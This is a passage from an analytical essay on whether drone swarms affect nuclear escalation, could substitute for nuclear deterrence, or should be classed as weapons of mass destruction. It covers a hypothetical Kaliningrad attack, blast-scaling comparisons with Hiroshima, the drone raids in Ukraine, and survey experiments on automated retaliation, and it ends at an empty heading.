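Drones could also give earlier and better warning. A line of them along a border could show that the other side's tanks had not moved, and Horowitz points out that software which recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. Such monitoring works well for tanks but badly for mobile missiles, because a drone that checks that a launcher is not preparing to fire also collects the information needed to destroy it.

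*Send In the Swarm*, an earlier CSIS commentary by Jensen, recommended swarms as a low-cost way to help Ukraine defend itself while limiting the risk of escalation. The intended targets were Russian artillery and missile units that were shelling Ukrainian cities. The advice is sensible for artillery inside Ukraine, but not for dual-capable missiles on Russian soil.

Governments are also readier to act when they have less to lose. Altmann and Sauer cite war games in which leaders were more willing to use force with uncrewed systems than with crewed ones. A crisis might therefore involve more incidents, each less likely to escalate. If drones made incidents three times as common and halved the chance that each would escalate, the overall risk would rise by about half.

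### A swarm attack on Kaliningrad

In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) argues that swarms can make it possible to attack again on battlefields where cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces. He considers how American forces might use swarms in three places, including Kaliningrad. Kaliningrad is a hard test because Russia keeps dual-capable Iskander missiles there. The region also has an early-warning radar near Pionersky and a weapons storage site, renovated by Russia, that may be able to hold nuclear warheads.

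Suppose that a conventional war between NATO and Russia has begun, and Iskander missiles are hitting the ports where American reinforcements land. The United States launches 300 drones from 20 kilometres inside Poland. They fly at 150 km/h towards air-defence radars and the Iskander base at Chernyakhovsk, about 35 kilometres beyond the border. They are programmed not to attack the warning radar, which is about 50 kilometres beyond the border.

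| Minutes after launch | What happens | What Moscow could see |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | The drones fly low to the border | Many slow objects, with unknown payloads and targets |
| 8 | They cross into Russia | A large attack from NATO territory that meets at least part of Russia's published condition for nuclear use |
| 8–22 | They jam and hit air-defence radars | Gaps in the air picture and conflicting reports from local units |
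| 22 | They reach the Iskander base | Attacks on a unit that can fire nuclear missiles |
| 28 | One damaged drone drifts off course and cuts the warning radar's power supply | No picture from one of the radars that watch for missiles from the west |
| 28–60 | The rest hunt for launchers that have left the base | Continuing losses, with no clear end to the attack |

The most dangerous moment is minute 28. Russian leaders would see a nuclear-armed enemy destroy dual-capable launchers and then blind a warning radar, even though American planners would see an accident. A missile launched from a submarine at that moment might land 10 to 30 minutes later. Russia has other radars with partly overlapping coverage, and its few warning satellites, if they were working, might show that nobody had launched anything. Its leaders would have to trust that incomplete information for about half an hour.

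Russian leaders would probably wait, since losing every launcher in Kaliningrad would barely affect Russia's ability to retaliate, but they would also want to save what was left. The region covers only about 15,000 square kilometres, so by the search formula for mobile launchers, a hundred drones would have roughly a 73 per cent chance of finding a given launcher in the open within two hours. Russian crews might therefore scatter quickly, and guards might move any warheads out of the storage site before the drones reached it.

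American drones would film the lorries leaving. Washington would then face a similar problem, because moving warheads to safety looks much the same as taking them to the launchers. Attacking the lorries would mean attacking nuclear weapons, but letting them go might allow Russia to prepare a nuclear strike on the ports.

The United States could reduce the danger by attacking only air defences, but the Iskander missiles would then keep hitting the ports. It could also tell Moscow in advance that the attack was conventional and would spare the radar. The message would have to arrive well before minute 28, and the Iskander crews could use the warning to leave their base before the drones arrived.

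## Whether swarms could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent

Swarms could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent only if the threat of a swarm attack frightened an enemy about as much as the threat of a nuclear one. Kallenborn concluded in 2020 that swarms could kill very large numbers of people but would probably be a "poor strategic deterrent", mainly because an enemy has so many ways to stop them. A large swarm might still look like a cheap substitute to a country without nuclear weapons. No treaty forbids it, and a drone factory doesn't attract international inspectors as a uranium-enrichment plant does.

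### What a deterrent by punishment needs

Fear of punishment will stop an attack only if the damage would be great, nearly certain and quick. The enemy must also lack a good defence, be unable to destroy the weapons first, and believe that their owner would use them. Nuclear missiles meet these requirements well, except that an enemy may doubt the owner's willingness to use them. Swarms meet most of the requirements poorly, but a threat to use them is easier to believe.

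Kallenborn thinks swarms could in principle do enough damage, because their owner can always add more drones or heavier weapons. Ten thousand drones with large bombs and missiles would pass almost any threshold for mass casualties, and a smaller number could break open the tanks at a chemical plant. But a deterrent also has to be reliable. Chemical and biological weapons can in theory kill enormous numbers of people but rarely have, because wind, temperature and humidity affect how they spread. Kallenborn expects weather to affect swarms less, although even a modest wind makes it hard for a small drone to take usable pictures.

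Kallenborn lists defences against drones that include machine guns, nets, lasers, microwaves, jamming, other swarms and false data that mislead the control software. Researchers at Bard College counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market. People facing a nuclear explosion can at best reach a hardened shelter in time. Kallenborn admits that the value of many drone defences was still uncertain. He cites a model by Loc Pham in which eight drones, four advanced Israeli Harpys and four bought off the shelf, overwhelmed an American destroyer and probably hit it four times. Jamming could have reduced the number of hits considerably.

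An imperfect defence is also much more useful against drones than against nuclear missiles. When it stops 80 of 100 incoming weapons, the twenty that get through can devastate twenty cities if they are nuclear warheads, but damage perhaps twenty buildings if they are drones.

Swarms are slow too. A drone flying at 180 km/h needs eleven hours to cover 2,000 kilometres, while a ballistic missile needs about ten minutes. The defender can use those hours to prepare interceptors, move people into shelters and attack the launch sites. Cheap drones also can't cross an ocean. China could threaten Taiwan with them from its own territory, but to threaten San Francisco it would have to hide them nearby in advance. If American police found the hidden drones in peacetime, the discovery might start a crisis.

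Swarms do much better at surviving a first strike. To defend a homeland, Kallenborn suggests storing the drones in different places around a city and bringing them together only to attack, so the enemy has no single base to destroy. Ordinary shipping containers of drones would be at least as hard to find as mobile missiles, and a government could afford many more of them. An enemy might do better to attack the commanders and radio links that pass on the launch order.

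Threats to use swarms are also easier to believe than nuclear threats. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that nuclear threats often lack credibility because attacking another nuclear power invites devastating retaliation, while attacking a non-nuclear state could bring sanctions, isolation and a lasting loss of reputation. Gottemoeller similarly argues that Ukraine exposed the weakness of Russia's nuclear threats. A government that sends drones against an enemy's power stations breaks no comparable taboo. However, an enemy that believes the threat may still decide that it can bear the damage.

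### Ten thousand drones against one atomic bomb

Suppose a country launches 10,000 drones at a city, each carrying 50 kilograms of explosive, and 2,000 get through, delivering 100 tonnes in total. The Hiroshima bomb had the energy of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or 150 times as much.

Comparing tonnage makes the drones look weaker than they are, because a single large explosion damages less area per ton than many small ones. Blast spreads in three dimensions, so the distance at which it reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield (the energy released). The ground area it covers grows with the square of that distance, or the two-thirds power of the yield.

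The Hiroshima bomb had 300,000 times the yield of one 50-kilogram charge, but its blast reached only about 67 times as far. If the bomb produced enough pressure to wreck an ordinary house 1.7 kilometres away, the small charge would produce the same pressure at about 25 metres. For N charges of yield y and one bomb of yield Y, the ratio of the areas is:

N × (y/Y)^(2/3) = 2,000 × (0.05/15,000)^(2/3) ≈ 0.45

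So the 2,000 drones cover about 45 per cent of the bomb's blast area with less than 1 per cent of its explosive energy. If about 4,500 got through, they would match it:

| Drones that get through | Explosive delivered | Share of the Hiroshima yield | Share of the Hiroshima blast area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 tonnes | 0.3% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 100 tonnes | 0.7% | 45% |
| 4,500 | 225 tonnes | 1.5% | 100% |
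| 10,000 | 500 tonnes | 3.3% | 223% |

No real attack would match the last column, which assumes that the drones space themselves so that no two blasts overlap. A swarm could do this better than massed drones, but not perfectly. The column also leaves out how long the pressure lasts. The blast from the small charge passes about 67 times faster, so a wall that would collapse under the bomb's sustained pressure may survive the same peak pressure from a drone. Strong concrete buildings would survive much closer to the explosion. In practice, a 50-kilogram warhead usually wrecks part of one building.

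The calculation also leaves out fire, radiation and shock. Fire burned about 11 square kilometres of Hiroshima, more than the nine square kilometres within 1.7 kilometres of the explosion. The bomb struck within seconds, before people could take shelter, whereas most people could reach a basement during a drone attack that lasted several hours. It also destroyed the hospitals and fire stations that might have saved some of the injured. According to Kallenborn, the bomb killed about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians.

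Drones make up for some of this with accuracy. Fifty drones that each destroy a large transformer could leave more people without electricity than 2,000 spread evenly over the city. A swarm built to punish an enemy would therefore probably harm the enemy's economy more than its population.

On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers dropped about 1,700 tonnes of incendiaries on Tokyo and killed roughly as many people as the atomic bomb later did in Hiroshima. To deliver the same load, about 34,000 drones carrying 50 kilograms each would have to reach their target, and they would probably do less damage in a modern city, which has far fewer wooden houses. Japan fought on for another five months after the raid, even as American bombers burned dozens of other cities.

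### The Cold War standard

American planners in the 1960s wanted to be able to do far more damage than one Hiroshima. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to absorb a Soviet first strike and then kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half its industry. His analysts thought that about 400 one-megaton warheads would be enough. By the same generous blast rule, about 30 million drones would have to reach their targets to cover the same area as those warheads. If defences stopped four in five, the attacker would have to launch about 150 million.

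McNamara's standard was partly a budgeting tool. He chose a level of damage beyond which extra warheads would add little, so that he could refuse the armed forces' requests for more. France relied on a much lower standard in the Cold War and threatened the Soviet Union with more harm than conquering France would be worth. By that reasoning, swarms might deter an attacker from seizing a disputed island if it expected to lose refineries worth more than the island. They would be far less likely to deter an enemy that thought its survival was at stake.

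### Russia's raids on Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have now used cheap drones for punishment on a scale that Kallenborn could not have studied in 2020. Most of these drones were launched in large numbers but did not coordinate with one another, so the raids are evidence of what numbers can achieve but not of what coordination would add.

In *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, the anonymous newsletter writer Owl Insight (2026) counts 6,421 drones that Russia launched at Ukraine in November 2026. Ukraine brought down 5,284 (82 per cent). At 50 kilograms of explosive each, the remaining 1,137 would have carried about 57 tonnes, although some were decoys and others probably carried heavier warheads. The 2,000 drones in the Hiroshima comparison would deliver nearly twice as much in a single attack.

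Ukraine's defences work less well against newer drones. In the last full week of November, Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of jet-powered drones and 91 per cent of other types, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). A jet-powered drone was about two and a half times as likely to get through. Jet-powered drones made up nearly 60 per cent of that week's launches, compared with 44 per cent for the month. Kallenborn's point about defences still holds, but a defender has to keep improving them. In *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (2026), Rannou reports that more than 630 drones flew over Kyiv between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as in the same period of 2025.

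The raids have caused great suffering without making Ukraine give in. Associated Press' *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026) describes strikes, especially on the power grid, meant to choke the economy and break public morale. It also reports that American-mediated talks have not affected the fighting. Russian attacks of all kinds killed 534 civilians in October, according to a headline on h.ua. At that rate, Russia would take about eleven years to kill as many civilians as the lowest estimate for Hiroshima. People can adapt to gradual damage by repairing power lines, buying generators and building better defences, but a nuclear attack would give them no time to do so.

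### Ukraine's raids on Russian refineries

Ukraine now appears to send more long-range drones than Russia. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) adds up the Russian Defence Ministry's daily reports and finds more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones reported shot down since the start of the year. The daily average rose from 118 in early 2026 to more than 500 in November, and the ministry claimed a record 1,441 on the night before 17 November. The ministry doesn't publish how many drones got through, so its figures can't give an interception rate, and it has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

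Nearly half of Ukraine's recorded strikes in November were on Russia's oil and gas industry, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), and the attacks affected around 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. "Affected" probably means that the refineries Ukraine hit have 60 per cent of the capacity, not that 60 per cent stopped working. President Trump announced a deal in October that would let Russia supply diesel to global markets, according to The Straits Times' *NATO general sets out tough military response to any 'foolish' Russian attack* (2026), so Moscow evidently expected to have diesel to export.

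Still, few countries have done this much damage to a nuclear power's economy from the air. The raids worry Moscow enough that Medvedev answered them with nuclear threats, but they have not made Putin stop the war. One possible reason is that stopping would hurt him more than the refinery damage does. Germany's foreign intelligence chief told lawmakers on 5 October that Putin could no longer end the attacks on Ukraine "without jeopardising his power base at home", according to The Straits Times' *NATO drafts plan to defeat Russian attack with drones and AI* (2026). If that is right, Ukraine would have to threaten something worse than damage to refineries to make him stop.

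### Deterring a war and ending one

Both campaigns attempt compellence, the use of threats or force to make an enemy change what it is already doing. Schwartz and Horowitz note that compellence is usually harder than deterrence, because a government that gives in does so publicly, while one that is deterred can pretend it never meant to attack.

Nuclear weapons are also bad at compellence. Schwartz and Horowitz cite work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. Drones have failed to end the war in Ukraine, but that doesn't prove they are a worse deterrent than nuclear weapons. Ukraine also had no large force of long-range drones in February 2022, so the war can't show whether such a force would have deterred Russia from invading.

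Ukraine's drones came closest to deterring Russian attacks in March 2025, when both governments agreed to a 30-day pause in strikes on energy infrastructure. Ukraine's ability to hit refineries probably gave Russia a reason to agree, but American pressure may have mattered more. Each side soon accused the other of breaking the pause.

Iran is a better test of deterrence because it had its drones before the war began. The United States and Israel knew that Iran had a large stock of missiles and Shahed drones, whose design Russia copied, when they attacked it in February 2026. Israel had said that none of the roughly 170 drones Iran launched at it in April 2024 reached its territory. By using its deterrent without doing much damage, Iran had given Israel good reason to think that it could withstand more.

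The 2026 war did, however, leave Europe critically short of advanced air-defence missiles, according to PBS News' *NATO commander says alliance does not want war* (2026). Defenders probably used more of these interceptors on ballistic missiles than on drones, since cheaper weapons can stop a Shahed. But the ability to drain an enemy's interceptors is still a threat, especially if the enemy needs them for another war.

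### Denial in the Taiwan Strait

A government that can't deter an enemy by threatening punishment may still convince it that an attack would fail. Swarms seem much better suited to this, because the drones would attack invading forces in a known place close to home.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, described the best-known plan of this kind in 2024. If China tried to invade Taiwan, he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay the Chinese fleet for about a month while other American forces arrived. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so slow transport ships would spend hours crossing it in the open. A ship at sea is far easier to find than a missile launcher in a forest. The defender also probably wouldn't need to sink nearly every transport to defeat the landing. Coordination would help drones switch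 from ships that were already sinking to those still afloat.

American production has not kept up with this idea. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme and promised thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. China manufactures most of the world's small drones and could send its own drones ahead of its fleet. It could also blockade Taiwan, which would then have to fight with whatever drones had survived the first missile attacks. Rough winter seas would hamper small boats and aircraft more than large ships.

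### NATO's plan for its eastern flank

General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, set out a similar idea in Warsaw on 12 October 2026. He said that NATO would block an attack, blunt it if it continued, and if necessary break the forces and the command system behind it. He did not say where NATO would do this or with which units. Meduza's *How would NATO defeat a Russian invasion?* (2026) relays a fuller account from The Wall Street Journal, in which drones and ground robots form an "autonomous zone" that holds back a Russian advance without heavy NATO losses. Long-range missiles would meanwhile hit command posts and air defences in Kaliningrad, near St Petersburg and in Belarus, so that NATO ground forces could counterattack.

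The strategy document that The Straits Times describes says that NATO wants the enemy to conclude that it cannot win. According to Großwald's *SACEUR Grynkewich Sets Out NATO's Theory of Victory in Warsaw* (2026), the plan doesn't seek Russia's strategic defeat. Świerczyński (2026), in *Grynkewich w Warszawie i jego „teoria zwycięstwa” z Rosją*, writes that Grynkewich's speech caused some disappointment because it outlined a firm but limited response instead of a plan to crush Russia. Such limits make sense against a nuclear power, which might use nuclear weapons if it thought its enemy meant to destroy the state.

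Much of the plan does not exist yet. Adamowski (2026) reports in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* that the first part, for stopping enemy drones, should begin to work in 2027. Some NATO members have performed badly in exercises that simulated drone warfare, according to PBS News, and others have had trouble detecting drones that entered their airspace. These weaknesses are public, so the plan is unlikely to deter Russia much before the equipment arrives.

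### Why denial doesn't replace nuclear threats

A simple model shows how denial could reduce a country's reliance on nuclear threats. Let p be the attacker's chance of success, V the value it places on winning, and C the cost it expects to pay, including any punishment. Attacking is worthwhile only if:

pV > C

If an attacker values victory at V and has a 60 per cent chance of success, the defender must threaten losses greater than 0.6V. If swarms cut that chance to 20 per cent, losses just above 0.2V are enough. The defender can then rely on a much smaller threat, which the attacker is more likely to believe. For NATO, this would reduce the need to persuade Russia that an American president would risk New York to save Tallinn.

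The same reasoning fails for a nuclear attack. No swarm can stop a ballistic missile, so p stays close to 1 if the attacker only wants to destroy a city. Only the threat of retaliation can keep C high enough. A country that replaced its nuclear weapons with drone swarms would be vulnerable to nuclear blackmail, even though it would be well protected against tanks.

Successful denial could also make that blackmail more likely. The missile strikes in NATO's plan would hit air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, over which Russia has already made nuclear threats. The better the plan worked, the more Russia would depend on its nuclear threat, and NATO would need its own nuclear weapons to make Russia hesitate.

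NATO is investing in both cheap drones and nuclear weapons, and does not treat swarms as an alternative to nuclear weapons. In an April speech to its Nuclear Policy Symposium, NATO (2026) said that nuclear deterrence was growing in importance and described its posture as a mix of nuclear, conventional and missile capabilities. It added that allies were increasingly providing conventional forces, including long-range precision weapons, to support nuclear operations.

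### Drones that nobody can call back

Some proposals would take people out of the decision to retaliate, to make retaliation more certain. The computer scientist Jeremy Straub has analysed a scenario resembling mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. His scenario uses swarms of autonomous drones that nobody can recall after launch. Kallenborn notes that Straub's article covers only a few scenarios and doesn't address theories about what makes something a weapon of mass destruction.

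Unlike ballistic missiles, drones may be in the air for many hours, during which the enemy could offer concessions or threaten something worse to persuade the owner to recall them. If nobody can recall the drones, the enemy gains nothing by trying. But the owner then loses the main safety advantage of a slow weapon, which is the time to call off the strike if it discovers that the attack it was answering never happened.

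Removing the recall order also doesn't guarantee that anyone will launch the drones. To guarantee a launch, the owner would have to let software order it. Even then, the enemy could shoot down most of the drones, so the damage would still be uncertain.

### Whether automatic threats are more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz tested automatic nuclear retaliation in three survey experiments in Britain, leaving conventional threats to future research. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically. Participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin's order was real.

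In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 11 to 20 per cent. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

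The third experiment, with 117 members of Parliament, had a different result. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not a computer was in control, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write more simply that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is accurate for the public in the first experiment, but it omits that the MPs did not rate automated threats as more credible.

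The effect would probably be smaller in a real crisis. A government can announce that it has automated its launch system, but its enemy can't easily check whether someone can still switch it off. In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed the order, which removed this doubt. A swarm's owner would also have difficulty convincing an enemy, since it could change the software overnight.

Automation would also strengthen a swarm threat less than a nuclear one. Suppose an enemy thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear threat will lead to an attack that kills 100,000 people, an expected loss of 5,000 lives. If automation raises the chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss doubles to 10,000. The enemy might already see a 90 per cent chance that a threatened swarm attack would be launched and kill 1,000 people, so automation could add at most 100 lives to the expected loss of 900.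 The swarm's owner would do better to spend its money on drones that are harder to shoot down.

The state would also have to choose what triggers the swarm. In the British experiments, the computer only had to detect missiles or strike aircraft. A system meant to answer drone raids would face a harder problem on a border where hundreds of drones cross on an ordinary night. If it launched only after heavy damage, an enemy could keep its raids just below that level, but if it launched after any raid, a single drone drifting off course could set off a major attack.

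## Whether swarms could be classed as weapons of mass destruction or limited by treaty

Chemical weapons are poor deterrents but can still kill a great many people, and governments class them with nuclear and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn thinks some drone swarms belong in the same class. If governments agreed, two existing treaties would restrict where they could station such swarms, but nuclear powers might also gain new grounds for using nuclear weapons.

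### Kallenborn's three tests

Kallenborn thinks none of the existing definitions is good enough, so he asks why governments treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differently from others. He finds three reasons. These weapons can kill very large numbers of people. They raise moral objections, mainly because their users can't spare civilians. Wind carries gas and germs, and a nuclear blast is too big to confine to soldiers. They also harm people in unusual ways, such as through disease or radiation, which call for unusual defences such as vaccines and protective suits.

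He then applies these tests to swarms. Any armed swarm could kill on a mass scale, because its owner can add more drones. If people choose the targets, a swarm is morally no different from other long-range weapons. An armed fully autonomous swarm is different, in his view, because its software can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. No swarm harms people in an unusual way, since drones carry ordinary guns and explosives. He concludes that only armed fully autonomous swarms qualify as weapons of mass destruction, though they pass only two of the tests.

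He doesn't explain why two are enough. Not every recognised weapon of mass destruction passes all three, since he says that radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material, don't easily cause mass casualties. But the American firebombing of Japanese cities in 1945 gets the same results as an autonomous swarm:

| Weapon | Can kill on a mass scale | Cannot spare civilians | Harms in an unusual way |
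|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swarm whose targets people choose | Yes | No | No |
| Armed fully autonomous swarm | Yes | Yes, for now | No |
| Firebombing of cities | Yes | Yes | No |

Kallenborn quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's reply that conventional bombing need not be so indiscriminate, whereas a weapon of mass destruction is indiscriminate by nature. Kallenborn's case therefore depends on whether autonomous swarms are indiscriminate by nature or only because their software is immature.

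### Adding more drones

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argues that swarms can exceed any threshold for mass casualties, whether one thousand or two thousand. He notes that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and says the larger group would have been a mass-casualty weapon if it had carried bombs. But these were preset light shows, so they are evidence about massed drones rather than swarms, and he does not count massed drones as weapons of mass destruction.

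The argument would also apply to almost any weapon, because an army can add more of them. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and small arms murdered at least half a million people, but nobody classes machetes as weapons of mass destruction.

Stuart Russell, the AI researcher behind the 2017 killer-drone film *Slaughterbots*, has a better version of the argument. He says that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". A rifle needs a soldier to fire it, and the Tokyo raid of March 1945 took nearly 300 bombers and a few thousand airmen, but a handful of people might launch 10,000 autonomous drones. However, a small team can also launch massed drones on preset routes, so the argument does not distinguish swarms from those.

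As a rule of thumb, Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, sets the threshold for classing a swarm as a weapon of mass destruction at 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade. Together they would carry about 180 kilograms of explosive, less than half the amount in one 2,000-pound bomb. The drones would cause mass casualties only if most of them found people in the open. He says the threshold needs more modelling to make it less arbitrary.

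An Air Force study suggests a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions. Governments could use it to compare swarms without predicting the result of a battle. But a swarm would get the same score over a crowded square as over an empty desert. A threshold of 1,000 drones would also exclude the 117 used in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

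Kallenborn's evidence on target recognition is dated. He cites a 2012 forecast by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that machines might achieve limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. By June 2025, Ukraine had drone software trained to recognise particular types of Russian aircraft.

Recognising a person as a lawful target is much harder. A man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier in uniform may be too badly wounded to fight. There is no public evidence that any drone in service can make these judgements reliably. Even software that rarely makes mistakes could kill many civilians, because civilians usually outnumber soldiers. Suppose a town holds 20,000 civilians and 200 soldiers, and the software recognises every soldier but mistakes one civilian in a hundred for one. It would select 200 civilians along with the 200 soldiers. It would still select two civilians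 if it mistook only one in 10,000.

Communication between drones can make errors worse. Kallenborn describes a drone that mistakes civilian vehicles for military transports and identifies them to the rest of the swarm as acceptable targets. Massed drones that don't communicate can't spread a mistake this way, although drones with identical software may all make it independently.

His claim therefore still seems right for swarms that hunt people in towns, but "inherently" is too strong. He uses the word in the Modern War Institute article, while the longer study says that such swarms will be indiscriminate in the near term. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day do better than soldiers, partly because they feel no fear or anger and can risk holding their fire. If Arkin is right, a swarm, unlike a nerve gas shell, could stop being a weapon of mass destruction after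 a software update.

Kallenborn accepts that software can already recognise some predefined targets, and that warships at sea are easier to identify than soldiers on land. Bombers on an airfield and large radars are also easier to identify. An autonomous swarm that attacked only such targets would endanger few civilians, so the moral objection would hardly apply, but the swarm could still threaten a country's nuclear forces or warning system. His classification therefore fits the swarms most dangerous to civilians much better than those most dangerous to strategic stability.

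A definition of weapons of mass destruction that requires them to be indiscriminate may not cover a swarm built for massacre. Kallenborn warns that a government might use swarms for genocide by programming them to select people by visible ethnic features. Such a swarm would be dangerous because it could distinguish between people.

Kallenborn's later handbook chapter, *Swarming Drones*, calls drone swarms "new weapons of mass destruction" without limiting the label to autonomous ones. His original argument does not support this broader claim, because he found no special moral objection to a swarm under human control.

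### The United Nations definition

The United Nations definition of weapons of mass destruction came in 1948 from the Commission for Conventional Armaments, a body under the Security Council. Kallenborn's study wrongly attributes it to the General Assembly in 1946. Susan Martin's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* explains that two Assembly resolutions that year called for the elimination of weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", a phrase from an American, British and Canadian declaration of November 1945.

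The UN definition of weapons of mass destruction lists atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also covers any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons on the list. The General Assembly reaffirmed this definition in 1977.

The commission was using the definition to settle the limits of its own work, which covered conventional arms, while a separate UN commission dealt with atomic energy. The definition did not ban anything. Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, had proposed defining weapons of mass destruction purely by effect. According to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, his version covered any invention that could kill and destroy "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake".

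The commission's members knew what incendiary bombs had done to Tokyo three years earlier, yet they left bombers and incendiaries off the list. This is strong evidence that they did not think a weapon counted as a weapon of mass destruction merely because it could destroy a city when used in large numbers. A supporter of Kallenborn could answer that the last clause covers weapons "developed in the future", and that autonomous swarms are new in a way that bombers were not.

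It is also unclear how destructive a new weapon must be to count as a weapon of mass destruction. If the standard is the Hiroshima bomb, about 4,500 drones would have to get through to match its blast area. Chemical weapons set a much lower standard, which Kallenborn thinks is too low to be useful, because an assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single ricin pellet, and a handgun is just as destructive. This reading seems too literal, since the commission presumably had in mind chemical weapons as armies use them.

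Governments have added many definitions. Seth Carus, a specialist at the US National Defense University, counted twenty used by the US government alone, according to Kallenborn. *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (Carus, 2012) identifies more than 40 with some official or semi-official standing, most of them variations on five. American criminal law has one of the broadest, which includes ordinary bombs and grenades. Prosecutors used it against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, whose weapons were pressure-cooker bombs. Under that definition, a terrorist with one drone and one grenade has a weapon of mass destruction.

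### How poison gas entered the class

Chemical weapons began as battlefield weapons. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Artillery killed many times more people in the First World War than gas, which by Kallenborn's figures caused more than 1.3 million casualties but only about 90,000 deaths.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. Over the next twenty years governments came to fear gas attacks on cities, and German chemists discovered nerve agents, which are far deadlier than chlorine. The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction put chemical weapons in the same class as the atomic bomb. Seventy-eight years after the chlorine attack at Ypres, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required its members to destroy their stocks under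 international inspection.

The history shows that a short-range battlefield weapon can be classed as a weapon of mass destruction even if it is less deadly than a nuclear weapon. This is the best precedent for Kallenborn's proposal. He also argues that arms control has been unusually successful for weapons of mass destruction. The five permanent members of the Security Council have all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas 32 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed out of the treaty banning landmines.

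Chemical weapons were relatively easy to give up. Masks protected trained soldiers against most gases, and a change of wind could blow the gas back at the side that released it. Armies find landmines more useful, which may explain why so many countries kept them. Nuclear weapons have been classed as weapons of mass destruction since 1948, and nine countries still keep them. Drones are among the most useful weapons in the war in Ukraine, so governments would probably resist classing swarms as weapons of mass destruction, or accept the label and keep their swarms.

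### What the label would change

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids them on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone of twelve nautical miles. Neither treaty defines the term. If armed, fully autonomous swarms were classed as such weapons, both treaties would apply to them without new negotiation.

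Kallenborn suggests that the seabed weapons ban might protect missile submarines. The protection would be small, because an attacker could search for submarines with unarmed drones, which the ban would not cover, and could keep armed drones moving through the water instead of resting them on the bottom.

He admits that governments might leave the treaties to keep their swarms. Leaving would also free them to put nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed. He thinks this is a reason to accept the limits, but a government might equally see it as a reason not to extend old treaties to a weapon nobody had in mind when writing them.

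The label might also make outside powers more willing to intervene in a war. Kallenborn cites a 2012 Washington Post poll in which 17 per cent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria. Support rose to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. But people had feared chemical weapons for almost a century, so the poll doesn't show that calling a swarm a weapon of mass destruction would have the same effect.

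The most serious consequence of classing swarms as weapons of mass destruction involves Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine. Paragraph 19(b) allows nuclear use if an enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or Russian forces abroad. Unlike the paragraph on air attacks, it doesn't require a massive launch or a border crossing. If Russia adopted Kallenborn's classification, an autonomous swarm attack on one Russian battalion in Syria could meet the condition.

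Kallenborn wants the United States to declare that such swarms fall under the treaties on weapons of mass destruction, and to set a size threshold. If the United States made the declaration before agreeing on a threshold, Russia could cite the declaration to justify a nuclear threat against a fairly small attack. This might make little difference in practice, because Russia already decides for itself what counts as "massive" or "critical", and has not answered much larger drone raids with nuclear weapons. India's policy would not change, because its exception names only chemical and biological attacks.

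### Counting drones and inspecting software

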